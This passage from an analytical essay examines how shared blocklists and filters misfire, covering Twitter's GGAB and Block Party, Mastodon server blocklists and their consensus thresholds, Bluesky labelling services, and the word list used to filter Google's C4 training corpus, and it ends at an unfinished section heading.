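But people could appeal only if they knew they were listed, and Block Bot did not tell them. The moderator explained that a notice would start arguments with people the list existed to avoid, and that many would never find out. She admitted that somebody listed by mistake might stay there for years without knowing there was anything to appeal. In 2015 a group called League for Gamers set up a website where anyone could check whether a Twitter account was on Block Bot or GGAB, and Brown looked up herself and her colleagues there. A lookup page like this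 is a fair compromise because people can find out whether they are listed without moderators having to write to thousands of potential harassers.

### A trade association endorses GGAB

The International Game Developers Association (IGDA) published advice for harassed developers on 19 November 2014 (IGDA, *Online Harassment Resource Now Available*, 2014). It linked to the Good Game Auto Blocker (GGAB), which it described as a tool to block "some of the worst offenders in the recent wave of harassment". Digitimes reported that after people on the list objected, IGDA changed the text to say that GGAB came from a third party and also blocked accounts that followed the offenders.

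One of those accounts belonged to Roberto Rosario, who chaired the association's Puerto Rico chapter. The Mary Sue described him as extremely unhappy to be labelled a harasser for following certain people. Harper replied on Twitter that "he probably shouldn't have followed known harassers of women". The association removed the link altogether shortly after Rosario found his name on the list.

Whether Rosario's entry was a false positive depends on how GGAB is described. His entry and KFC's were apparently correct under the published rule, but the claim that he was among the worst offenders was baseless. By first describing the accounts on the list that way, the association accused thousands that technically belonged on it, many of them falsely. It later described the list accurately, but the first description had already spread.

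A blocked game designer in Italy told Jhaver and colleagues that an association supposed to protect him was accusing him instead. Many others felt the same. When the association surveyed developers in 2015, it asked nothing about blocklists, yet 103 respondents brought up GGAB in 174 separate comments. Gosse and O'Meara found no favourable comment among them and nobody who reported using the tool. They sorted the complaints into three main groups:

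| Complaint | Comments | Share of the 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of opinions | 77 | 44% |
| Guilt by association | 42 | 24% |
| Harm to job prospects | 22 | 13% |

The survey shows that some blocked people worried about much more than losing access to strangers' tweets. It does not show that developers in general disliked GGAB, because the 103 were only about 3.5% of the 2,928 respondents. People who are content with a tool also seldom mention it unprompted, especially in a survey run with the organisation that had stopped recommending it.

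The fear about jobs is the most serious of these complaints and the least well supported. Gosse and O'Meara quote a respondent who said the list had cut off contact with potential employers, and a few of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed claimed professional harm, but neither study verified a lost job. Gosse and O'Meara insist that GGAB was not an industry blacklist. That accurately describes what Harper built, but a developer who saw the industry's own association recommend it as a list of harassers could still reasonably wonder whether employers would use it as a blacklist.

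### Blocking contagion

Jhaver and colleagues use the term "blocking contagion" for what happens when people copy a popular list into new lists. Each copy carries the original's false positives to new subscribers, who may never have heard of the person who made them.

Personal blocklists made it easy for a block to spread beyond the dispute that caused it. Suppose Alice blocks Dana after a petty argument, and Bob subscribes to Alice's list. Bob's account now blocks Dana too. If Bob shares his own list, his subscribers will also block Dana and may assume that Bob had a reason. If Alice later unblocks Dana, the copied blocks remain, so Dana has to find Bob and everyone else who copied the entry and persuade them one by one. With a DNSBL, deleting the entry soon ends the block for every subscriber.

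Wil Wheaton, an actor with a large following, described being in Bob's position. In *The world is a terrible place right now*, Wheaton (2018) wrote that thousands of accounts had attacked him during GamerGate and that he had signed up to a blocklist for protection. He did not know that it included many trans women, and he then shared a list of his own with those women on it. When he found out, he tried to remove them. He stopped sharing the list after learning that innocent people were still on it.

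Two other accounts describe a similar case. In 2016 a blogger quoted by Jhaver and colleagues complained that an influential woman had put many transgender users on her personal blocklist over minor disagreements. The blogger wrote that the technology workers, feminists and celebrities who subscribed to the list therefore blocked those users too. A subscriber whom the researchers interviewed had turned against blocklists after a woman with a large following shared hers. According to the subscriber, she claimed that it held mostly trolls and men's rights activists, but it cut many innocent people off from several communities. The blogger and the subscriber may have meant the same woman. Wheaton did not say whose list he had used, so it is unclear whether it was hers. None of the three said how many people were affected.

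Wheaton's apology was half-hearted. He wrote that his memory of vicious attacks from many of the people listed by mistake overwhelmed any wish to apologise to them and made him wonder whether blocking them had been such a bad idea. Some of them may well have attacked him, but perhaps out of anger that he had already helped to block them. The list would then have produced some of the hostility that seemed to justify it.

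He was more generous with individuals who asked politely. Two months earlier, in *regarding blocklists, trolls, twitter's systemic inaction against abuse*, Wheaton (2018) had explained that he sometimes blocked every follower of an abusive account. This was cruder than GGAB, since following one person was enough to get someone blocked. He accepted that it caught many innocent people, compared it to using a nuclear bomb where he needed a rapier, and offered to fix mistakes. When a personal-finance blogger asked in the comments, he unblocked her within four hours and apologised. That kind of appeal works very well until others copy the entry, after which the person who made the mistake can correct it only on their own account.

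Attackers can also exploit contagion. Block Party, a company that made anti-harassment tools, warns in *How we designed block lists to avoid the dragnet effect* that people have deliberately slipped members of marginalised groups, especially trans people, into long lists of supposed harassers. This is a simple form of capture, and it works because hardly anybody checks a long list. At ten seconds an account, a person would need about 27 hours to review the 9,823 accounts on GGAB.

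Block Party therefore limited its own lists to 100 accounts, which takes about 17 minutes at the same pace. It showed users the accounts before blocking them and provided no built-in way to share a list. Blocking everyone on GGAB would have required 99 such lists, and a person receiving hundreds of abusive tweets an hour has no time for that. The limit, which Block Party presented as an experiment, probably suited people with a few dozen persistent harassers better than the targets of a mass campaign.

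Jhaver and colleagues suggest making first blocks temporary and lengthening them only for people who misbehave again. Expiry would also help with contagion if copied entries expired too. They also propose requiring central moderators' permission to copy a list. That seems less promising, because it would be hard to enforce for lists that anybody can read, and the central moderators would gain much of the power that these lists had taken from Twitter.

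### Is it enough that subscribers choose?

Geiger defends shared blocklists by arguing that harassment already limited who could speak on Twitter before the lists existed, because its targets left or made their accounts private. The usual advice to make an account private protects people by removing them from public discussion, whereas a blocklist lets them stay. Geiger uses the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term "counterpublics" for groups that a supposedly open forum tends to exclude, and sees blocklists as a way for these groups to take part on their own terms. On this view, critics who worry only about the people on a list overlook those whom the listed people had been driving away.

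The lists were also optional, unlike Twitter's own moderation. The largest lists published their entries and rules, so people could decide whether they agreed before signing up. A person on a list could still post to anyone who didn't use it, and the right to speak does not include a right to be heard by a particular stranger. Even Brown, who was on one of the lists, could not get very upset about a system that people joined voluntarily.

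This is a good answer to the charge of censorship when a subscriber knows roughly what a list contains and uses it for a personal account. Several of the cases above don't fit that description. Wheaton chose his blocklist, but he did not choose to block trans women and apparently would have refused. People who subscribed to his list knew even less about what it contained. The blocked game designer in Italy faced an accusation that his professional association had published to everyone, not only to subscribers. Copying a list and endorsing it both affect people who never agreed to the operator's judgement, so the subscriber's consent cannot justify them.

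Scale also matters, because a listed person who loses almost nothing when one stranger blocks them could lose a good deal if most people in their profession did. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Ingram that lists like these could be used politically to silence particular groups, and that private lists worried her because nobody could inspect them. She still preferred them to letting Twitter decide. Ingram also reported that one widely shared list included Caroline Criado-Perez, a British feminist writer who had herself been the target of a long abuse campaign on Twitter.

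Geiger acknowledged these problems and reported that the developers also worried about wrong entries. The defence remains persuasive for the tools themselves. It would have been wrong to deny harassed people a working filter because some onlookers would lose access to their tweets. But the operator and anyone who recommends the list owe the listed people an accurate description of it, which takes little effort. The Block Bot moderator rewrote some of the website's harsher wording to make clear that an entry was not a judgement of anyone's character, and found that listed people were less upset.

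### Dependence on Twitter

All of these tools worked through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read data from an account and act on its behalf. Twitter had built the API largely for uses such as smartphone apps. Geiger pointed out in 2016 that blocklists operated only with the company's tacit approval, since its staff could shut them out at any time.

The company eventually did so by raising its prices. Block Party's founder, Tracy Chou, had an agreement with Twitter's previous management that gave her free access to its data. When the agreement expired, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter asked for $42,000 a month, she told TIME. Block Party could not pay it. Chou suspected that Twitter had set its prices for companies that train AI models. Block Party also needed a lot of data, which it used to protect people from abuse.

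Block Party (2023) announced on 30 May that its Twitter tools would stop working the next day. Users could still log in and view their lists, but the lists would no longer block anyone. It also said that most other safety tools built on Twitter's API had already shut down. It is unclear when Block Together closed, or whether Twitter's API prices contributed.

No single company could have ended all email blocklists in this way, because nobody owns email. A mail administrator who lost Osirusoft or SORBS could switch to another list the same day. Twitter's users could not, because every alternative also depended on Twitter. The blocks that Block Party had already made presumably stayed in place, since Twitter stored them in each user's account, but users could no longer undo them through Block Party. Block Party advised users to mute notifications from certain types of account in Twitter's own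 settings, and moved on to a browser extension that helps people adjust their privacy settings.

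## Shared server blocklists on Mastodon and labelling services on Bluesky

No company can switch off blocklists on Mastodon the way Twitter switched off Block Party's. Mastodon is free software for running a small social network. Thousands of people and groups run it on their own servers, which exchange posts with each other and with servers that use compatible software, forming a network called the fediverse. Each server has its own rules, and its administrator can block any other server. Bluesky, a newer network that one company mostly runs, lets outsiders label posts and accounts and lets users decide much of what those labels do.

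### Why blocking a server affects people who did nothing

A Mastodon moderator can block individual accounts on other servers but cannot discipline their owners. If harassment keeps coming from one server, the moderator can ask its administrator to stop it. If the administrator ignores the request, or is one of the harassers, the moderator may have to block the whole server. This cuts off everyone with an account there, including people who took no part in the harassment.

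Hachyderm's *Blocklists*, a Mastodon server's guide to blocklists, explains that administrators can "limit" another server as a milder alternative to suspending it. Limiting keeps that server's posts out of the common timeline but still lets people follow individual accounts there. A full suspension ends all contact and deletes the follows between the two servers. In late 2023, an administrator who suspended a server by mistake could not restore those follows.

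Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured how server blocks affect the people they cut off. They found 258 active accounts on 71 blocked servers that had previously replied to someone on the blocking server, and matched each account with a similar one that no block had affected. By their estimate, a typical cut-off account went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after it, a fall of 21%, while the matched accounts were at 22.8. People on the blocking servers posted about as much as their own comparison group. Using an automated classifier, the researchers found no measurable change in the toxicity of posts from either side.

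The researchers did not separate harassers from bystanders, so some of the lost posts may have come from harassers. But administrators who block a server apparently see little loss of activity among their own users, so they have little reason to check whether the block was fair. Blocks are meant to protect users on the servers that impose them, so they may have worked even though toxicity did not change. Still, the unchanged toxicity gives no support to the hope MAPS had for email, that cutting off bystanders would make the blocked side behave better.

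### Few servers say whom they block, or why

For *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), Zhang, Hwang and colleagues checked the public "About" pages of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 of them (20.1%) published a blocklist, and only 169 of those (about 9% of all the servers checked) gave reasons for any of their blocks. Some servers without a public list may have blocked nobody, or shown the list only to their own members. Among servers with at least 1,000 active users, 45% published a list, compared with 14% of those with fewer than 25.

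Among the 169 servers that gave reasons, 70% mentioned spam, 50% harassment or trolling, and 38% hate speech. Almost a quarter mentioned Facebook or its owner, Meta, whose social network Threads can exchange posts with Mastodon. Many administrators object to connecting with Meta, but blocking Threads is a different sort of decision from blocking a server full of spam.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed eleven Mastodon moderators and one experienced user who writes about the fediverse. Some wanted to keep their servers open and relied on users to report trouble. One of them compared the ideal server to New York, where people run into everything as soon as they step outside. Others blocked early because they expected many complaints about the same servers a few months later. A third group reviewed each block by hand and disliked applying "someone else's moral judgment" to an entire community.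 Moderators moved between these positions. One who reviewed blocks carefully would still consider importing a shared list if neo-Nazi servers appeared faster than one person could handle.

The experienced user thought a mistaken block caused at most "some temporary loss of communication", which anyone affected could ask to have reversed. That understates the harm when a suspension deletes people's follows. It also assumes that those affected discover the block, but Mastodon doesn't normally notify them.

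Several of the twelve interviewees asked for what fediverse moderators call receipts, which are records of when a block began, who made it and what evidence supported it. One wanted the record to show whether a block had come from somebody else's list, which would help with the blocking contagion seen on Twitter. Another proposed that a server's moderators vote on doubtful cases, and a third proposed a public "suspect list" on which moderators from different servers could comment and vote. Seven liked being able to filter blocks by category, such as spam or harassment. However, the researchers showed a prototype with category filters during the interviews, so this approval is weaker evidence of demand than an unprompted request.

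One of the more useful suggestions was to show administrators how many of their own members follow accounts on a server before they block it, so that they can see some of the collateral damage in advance. Public reasons for blocks are harder to get because volunteers often don't have time to write them down. Some moderators who kept notes found them useful for remembering their own decisions.

### How many lists have to agree

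Mastodon has let administrators upload a whole blocklist at once since early 2023, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse*. Several people and groups publish lists for this purpose. Most of these lists combine the blocks of other servers and include a server only when enough of them agree, but they differ a great deal on how many is enough:

| List | Whose blocks count | Agreement needed | Other ways onto the list |
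|---|---|---|---|
| Seirdy's Tier-0 | 27 blocklists chosen by one moderator, who keeps their names private | 15 of 27 | Manual exceptions |
| CARIAD | Large, established Mastodon servers | 51% | IFTAS's own reviewed list of harmful servers |
| The Bad Space | Servers committed to moderating against racism, transphobia and similar abuse | Two | None described |

In *My Fediverse blocklists* (2023), the pseudonymous fediverse moderator Seirdy asks people not to import any of the lists before reading how they work, and suggests that sceptics treat them as collections of reports.

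Agreement is very effective against mistakes if the sources make them independently. Suppose each of 27 sources has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a particular harmless server. The chance that at least 15 of them do so is

$$\sum_{i=15}^{27}\binom{27}{i}(0.1)^i(0.9)^{27-i}\approx 5\times 10^{-9}$$

or about 5 in a billion. Now suppose that 14 of the 27 simply import the same outside list, which also has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the harmless server immediately has 14 votes and needs only one more from the other 13 sources. The chance of a wrong entry becomes

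$$0.1\times\left(1-0.9^{13}\right)\approx 0.075$$

That is about 7 in 100, roughly 14 million times the earlier figure, even though the published rule is still 15 out of 27.

Seirdy knew about this problem. An earlier version of Tier-0 used 20 sources and required 11 votes instead of 10 because one source was too similar to another list. Raising the threshold by one cancels one copied vote, but this approach fails when many votes are copied. Cancelling the 13 surplus votes in the example would raise the threshold from 15 to 28, and there are only 27 sources.

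A better remedy is to count connected sources, such as servers that share moderators, as one. The Nexus' *Blocklists in the fediverse* passes on this suggestion. The example would then have 14 independent votes, and requiring eight of them would reduce the chance of a wrong entry to about 2 in 100,000. But this method requires knowing which sources are connected. Seirdy can compare the 27 lists to find out, but subscribers can't, because they don't know which lists were included.

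Sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other's lists. Four of the twelve people Zhang and colleagues interviewed followed the hashtag #FediBlock, where users report servers they have had trouble with. A convincing but false report there could mislead many administrators at once.

A high threshold also misses more servers that deserve a block. The next table assumes independent sources and a harmful server that each source has a 50% chance of blocking:

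| Rule | Harmless server listed, if each source errs 10% of the time | Harmless server listed, if each errs 1% of the time | Harmful server listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of nine sources | 61% | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| Two of nine | 23% | 0.3% | 98% |
| 15 of 27 | 5 in a billion | Practically zero | 35% |

The two-source rule suits people who expect abuse and have careful sources, while a majority rule suits those who mainly fear losing contact with harmless people. The choice greatly affects how many servers are blocked. In autumn 2023, The Bad Space's files contained more than 1,600 servers that at least two sources had acted against. Half of the sources had acted against about 650, and at least 90% had acted against 131.

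A consensus threshold cannot remove a prejudice that most of the sources share. IFTAS admits that CARIAD's sources favour the views of white people and of richer countries, and that large servers tend to preserve their connections with other large servers while blocking small ones more freely. The experienced user in the interviews similarly argued that a consensus of the biggest servers would not protect Black or trans users. In 2026 the list also included Threads, because enough of the sources had blocked it. The entry was correct under CARIAD's rules, but a new administrator who only wanted to keep out harassers could reasonably call it a false positive. IFTAS warns administrators to exempt Threads if they want to stay connected to it.

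### The 2023 dispute over The Bad Space

The Bad Space is a searchable catalogue of servers with poor moderation. Its developer, known as Ro, had helped run Play Vicious, one of the few Black-led servers in the fediverse. Play Vicious closed in 2020 after prolonged harassment. In August 2023 Ro published a plan for a set of safety tools called the Federation Safety Enhancement Project. The plan allowed blocklists from any source, but its first version would have used The Bad Space.

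In mid-September a programming error caused The Bad Space to list servers that only one source had acted against. Dozens appeared by mistake, including tech.lgbt and a server run by trans women for trans people. One source had limited the latter because of its "unfortunate branding". At a 1% error rate per source, requiring one source instead of two makes a wrong entry about 25 times as likely.

Critics objected that the list named trans and queer communities as dangerous, had no obvious appeals process and might soon be included in software that other administrators would install. Some called it "pure concentrated transphobia". They had reason to worry, because shared blocklists on Twitter had already cut off many trans people. The error also didn't account for every queer-friendly server on the list.

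Supporters replied that the fediverse had failed to give Black users the protection they needed, and that critics were treating a week-old bug as proof of malice. Ro acknowledged the error quickly, fixed it about a week later and dropped the source that had objected to the server's name. Nobody was using The Bad Space as an automatic blocklist at the time. Supporters also objected to describing the dispute as one between Black people and trans people, which left out Black trans people, many of whom supported the project.

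Much of this account comes from The Nexus of Privacy's *It's possible to talk about The Bad Space without being racist*, whose author supports The Bad Space and advises IFTAS. The article concedes that the list probably contained other errors. It also notes that the charge of bias was hard to settle because, without a census of who runs fediverse servers, nobody could tell whether trans-led servers were overrepresented on the list.

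The critics were right about the design, because a two-source rule without an appeals process was not ready to block anything automatically. The error showed how much damage it could have done. The evidence that anyone had set out to target trans people was much weaker. Tech.LGBT's moderators published a long retrospective that October and later removed some speculation about the cause of the bug because they had not verified it.

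By then, the argument had done more harm than the catalogue's entries. Racists used it to harass Ro, and attackers flooded the project's website with traffic. Servers blocked each other over what their moderators had said about The Bad Space. Ro stepped back, and the foundation that had paid for the plan put the safety tools on hold. The catalogue outlasted the dispute, and Fediverse Report still described it as a current project in 2025.

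### What became of the IFTAS services

Unlike Seirdy and Ro, IFTAS tried to provide blocklists as an organisation with published policies. Its draft specification, *CARIAD* (2024), set out who could be a source, how entries would end and how to appeal. A listed server's administrator could appeal for free by writing from an address at that server, and would normally get a decision within three business days. This is close to what Lewis and Sergeant recommended for email. One flaw is that the appeal had to include evidence that "the issue has been resolved", which is awkward for an administrator who says there never was an issue.

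Administrators could apply the list through FediCheck, a web service that updated the blocks on their servers. IFTAS designed FediCheck to remove an entry from every subscribing server once CARIAD dropped the entry. This solved the problem of stale copies and suited people with little time. Four of the twelve people Zhang and colleagues interviewed used FediCheck, and one said that the people running a small server had no time to do the work themselves.

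IFTAS then ran out of money. *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* put the organisation's annual budget at $1.2 million. IFTAS had applied for $300,000 of that in grants and secured nothing. Much of the cost came from a service that detected images of child sexual abuse, which required extensive legal work. In March 2025, IFTAS (2025) closed that service, along with FediCheck and a labeller it ran on Bluesky. It published FediCheck's code and kept the site online in read-only mode. IFTAS's discussion forum for moderators closed that autumn.

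IFTAS's *deprecation notice cariad domain observatory transition* (2026) said in July 2026 that the website supplying CARIAD would probably close by the end of September, that it was already broken, and that people should stop using it. The lists are still available as files. Administrators can now download versions of CARIAD that require 51%, 66% or 80% agreement, as well as lists that IFTAS reviews by hand. The choice of thresholds is an improvement because each administrator can decide how to balance missed servers against wrong blocks.

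Files are less reliable for distributing corrections than FediCheck, which removed old entries automatically. An administrator who uploads a file once keeps its mistakes until somebody removes them. Some fediverse software can fetch new versions automatically, but it needs the right address. IFTAS described the address of one CARIAD file, created in June 2026, as permanent, then scheduled the file's retirement for 30 September. IFTAS did tell people where to find the replacement, which SORBS did not do for its subscribers.

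### How labelling works on Bluesky

A server block combines a judgement about a server with a decision about what to do. Bluesky separates the two. Posts on Bluesky enter a public stream that anybody can read. A labelling service, or labeller, reads the stream and publishes labels such as "spam" or "rude", each attached to a post or account. Users choose which labellers to subscribe to and, for most labels, whether Bluesky hides the material, shows it behind a warning or ignores the label.

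To withdraw a label, a labeller publishes a retraction in the same stream. As with a DNSBL, subscribers don't need to delete anything, because they rely on the labeller's current labels rather than a copy of them.

Bluesky opened the system to outside labellers in March 2024, after running its own for almost a year. By 1 May, 62 accounts had announced themselves as labellers, but only 36 had issued a label, according to Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024), in *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*. Outside labellers produced 88.7% of all labels that April. This sounds like a rapid transfer of power, but most of the labels had little to do with abuse:

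| Outside labeller | Labels issued by May 2024 | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image descriptions | 1,360,224 | 99 |
| Screenshots, by origin | 76,599 | 301 |
| Animated GIFs | 73,875 | 88 |
| AI-generated imagery | 56,517 | 546 |
| Spoilers for the game Final Fantasy 14 | 10,024 | 15 |

The labeller for missing image descriptions had issued about 40% of all labels ever published on Bluesky, including official ones. Subscriptions are private, so likes are the best available sign of a labeller's popularity. The labeller for AI imagery had over five times as many likes as the one for missing image descriptions, but had issued about one twenty-fourth as many labels. Label counts are therefore a poor guide to which labellers affect what people see.

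The busiest labellers typically responded in under ten seconds, which suggests that they were automated. Only 3.2% of labelled items had labels from more than one service, and only nine items had the same label from two labellers. The Bad Space requires two sources to agree, but a user could not have required this of the labellers because they covered different subjects.

### How well the official labeller works

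The Bluesky Moderation Service, which the company runs itself, applies to every user by default. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, counted 18.3 million labels from it in 2025. They retrieved 10.7 million of the labelled posts and measured how long each label had taken to appear. They also judged a sample of about 111 posts for each of nine labels:

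| Label | Posts retrieved | Median delay | Researchers agreed the post was unsafe | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 7,360,828 | 5.5 seconds | 100% | Hide |
| Sexual | 2,243,593 | 6.2 seconds | 86% | Warn |
| Self-harm | 10,187 | 10.2 seconds | 92% | Warn |
| Rude | 219,712 | 8.4 days | 51% | Hide |
| Intolerant | 38,021 | 13.0 days | 67% | Warn |
| Threat | 11,640 | 10.8 days | 89% | Hide |

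The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels in their sample, which represented all nine labels equally. In practice, most labels are "porn", and weighting the results by the number of posts with each label raises agreement to about 95%. The weighted figure better describes the average label, but it obscures errors in less common ones such as "rude".

The low figure for "rude" is also partly unfair to Bluesky. Nearly all the posts with that label were replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the posts they answered. A remark that looks harmless alone can be nasty in context, and vice versa. Labels like this are a doubtful standard for testing other moderators, human or automatic. For example, *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared AI models as moderators and collected Bluesky's "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels. When a model disagrees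 with one of these labels, the model may be right.

Bluesky leaves unsafe posts unlabelled much more often than it labels posts wrongly. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers considered 27 unsafe, and Bluesky had labelled only six of those (22%). With so few cases, the true share could be from about 11% to 41%. All six had the kind of label that Bluesky applies automatically. It caught none of the 17 posts that needed a label such as "rude" or "threat", presumably because moderators mostly look at posts that users report.

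Bluesky uses a commercial classifier from the company Hive to score each image for about a hundred kinds of content. Fixed rules then convert the scores into labels. Under the rules that Bluesky published in 2024, an image needed a self-harm score of at least 0.96 to get a self-harm label. Singh and colleagues found 36 unsafe images that the system had missed. In 22 cases, the classifier had detected something but scored it below the threshold, and in the other 14 it had given high scores in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Lower thresholds would catch more of these images but cause more mistakes. The system already makes some bad ones, such as labelling posts with an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as self-harm.

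### Moderation lists

Bluesky also has moderation lists, which work more like the Twitter blocklists. Any user can make one, and subscribers can mute or block everyone on it. These lists are open to the same abuses.

There seems to be no published study of how often people misuse moderation lists. The closest figure comes from Singh and colleagues, who counted 96,691 official labels in 2025 on records other than posts, accounts and profiles. Those records include moderation lists, but also feeds and other items, and the figure doesn't show how many of the labels went to lists or why. It shows at most that the official service can act against a list, which is useful if the list's title is abusive. Finding out that a list with an innocent title contains the wrong people would take much more work.

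### Who decides what a label does

Separating labels from actions makes mistakes less harmful. A user who doubts a labeller can choose to see a warning instead of having the post hidden. If the label is wrong, the user has to click through the warning but doesn't lose contact with a friend. Labels also let people with different tastes use the same service. Mastodon administrators can limit another server instead of suspending it, but their choice still applies to all their members.

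Many users probably never change the settings, so the labeller's recommended action takes effect. Oddly, Bluesky's service hides "rude" posts by default but only puts a warning on "intolerant" ones, which it defines as discrimination against protected groups. If the researchers' judgements were right, about 108,000 of the posts labelled "rude" were acceptable, and users with the default settings would not have seen them in their feeds. The true number is probably lower because of the missing context, but it is unlikely to be small.

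Bluesky users can't override some labels. They can't unsubscribe from the official service, which can remove a post or an account from the network with a special takedown label. It applied this label to at least 214,000 posts in 2025. Bluesky also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with local law. Anyone connecting from those countries is subject to them and can't change what the labels do. These labellers have issued only 115 labels so far, but the company has kept the final decision where governments or its own rules require one.

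A label can also harm the person labelled, even if every subscriber ignores it. By May 2024, labellers had attached "transphobia" to 311 accounts and "impersonation" to 575. Both labels are public accusations, and some of the accused may be innocent. The game designers on GGAB objected to being publicly accused in this way when the IGDA recommended the list, and letting subscribers choose between hiding and warning would not have helped them.

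Corrections are slower than the original labels. In its 2024 moderation report, Bluesky said it mostly used the label "sexual-figurative" when artists appealed because the automatic system had mistaken their drawings for something more explicit. Half of those labels arrived more than 10.8 days after the post, and a quarter took over 43 days. Part of the delay may be the time before the artist appealed. Still, most posts get nearly all their attention in the first day or two, so a correction after ten days does little good.

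Outside labellers could offer a better service, but users have to find them first, and nobody has shown how most of them could fund more than a hobby project. IFTAS had expertise and public goodwill and still closed its labeller. Singh and colleagues left outside labellers for later research, so it is not clear how many of those active in 2024 still matter. The official service still matters because it reaches nearly 40 million users, who never had to choose it.

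Someone who objects to that could in theory ignore the company's decisions by building a rival to the part of Bluesky that applies labels. But Balduf and colleagues point out that this part has to collect and store the labels from every labeller. Each new labeller gives users more choice within Bluesky and makes a rival slightly more expensive to build.

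## A public list of offensive words used to filter AI training data

A Bluesky user can overrule a wrong label because the labelled post is still there. Language model developers, however, often filter text before training, and a user of the finished model can't restore what they removed. In 2019, Google researchers filtered hundreds of millions of web pages using a list of offensive words that a stock image company had posted in a public code repository. The result was the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text that Google used to train its T5 language model and that other developers later adopted.

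### From search suggestions to training data

Shutterstock, which sells stock images, compiled *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The list's introduction gives the test for including a word as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures.

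By that test, "sex" is a sensible entry. A customer who wants pictures for a sex education leaflet loses only a suggestion and can still type the word.

C4's rule was much harsher. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the collection, the researchers removed any page that contained any word on the list. For some other unwanted text, such as the common warning to switch on JavaScript, they deleted only the line it appeared on.

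A rule that rejects a page for a single word is hardest on long pages. If each word has a chance $q$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words survives only if none of them is, so the chance of losing it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of removal and a 5,000-word report has a 39% chance, even though the report's language is no ruder.

Shutterstock invited anyone to add words, particularly in languages other than English, but a maintainer had to accept each change. By early 2025, 72 people had proposed 99 changes, of which 18 were accepted, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Proposals took almost two years on average to close, and none of the eight from the previous year had been accepted. The slow pace made it hard for any group to take control of the list, but also hard to fix mistakes.

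### What the word filter removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built C4 with and without the word filter and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), which held 42 billion of the 198 billion words and punctuation marks (21%). The average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed, as one would expect from the formula.

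To find out what the removed pages were about, the researchers took 100,000 of them at random and had software sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Among the rest, some groups dealt with medicine, law, politics, religion or infant care, and others consisted of hate speech. The researchers did not count the harmless pages, but a filter meant to remove obscenity evidently removed a great deal of ordinary writing.

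They then searched for 22 kinds of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that references to sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these removals matched the filter's purpose, although a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The harmless pages included discussions of same-sex marriage.

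The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to assign each page to its most likely variety of English. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English and 7.2% in all other varieties. They suggest this is partly because the filter applies the list regardless of who is speaking. The list includes a word that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

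These removal rates do not explain most of the shortage of African American English in C4. Only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in that dialect, and restoring the 42% that were removed would raise the share to roughly 0.11%. Web pages may contain little writing in the dialect, or C4's language filter, which kept only pages with at least a 99% probability of being English, may have rejected some of it. The model used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets, so it may also misclassify longer and more formal text.

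Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to filter web text at all. They expected models trained on the filtered text to work worse for the people it left out. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Filters after C4

C4 is an old dataset, and newer ones rely more on classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open multilingual model, scored documents with toxicity classifiers for individual languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5%. The classifiers take context into account, but a fixed percentage removes the same share of text no matter how toxic the collection is.

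*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes an open French and English project that still used C4's filters on some of its web text, including one that removes documents with "toxic words".

For many commercial models, nobody outside the company knows which filtering method it used. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about their filters. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention filtering harmful text. If a developer keeps a flawed word list private, outsiders cannot do the kind of audit that exposed problems in C4.

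Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters over fresh web text and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Shutterstock's list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters for writing quality removed far more. One that favoured text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed 33% of mentions of Western women and 45% of mentions of Western men. A developer who worries only about the word list may therefore miss the filter that shapes the data most. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, similarly suggests that quality filters may have affected Dolma, another open dataset, more than toxicity classifiers did.

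A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Shutterstock's list matched 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The sample left out every sentence that passed all four filters, so these figures don't measure how likely an ordinary mention is to be removed.

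Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The usual error rate may well be lower, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

### Sending a match to a classifier

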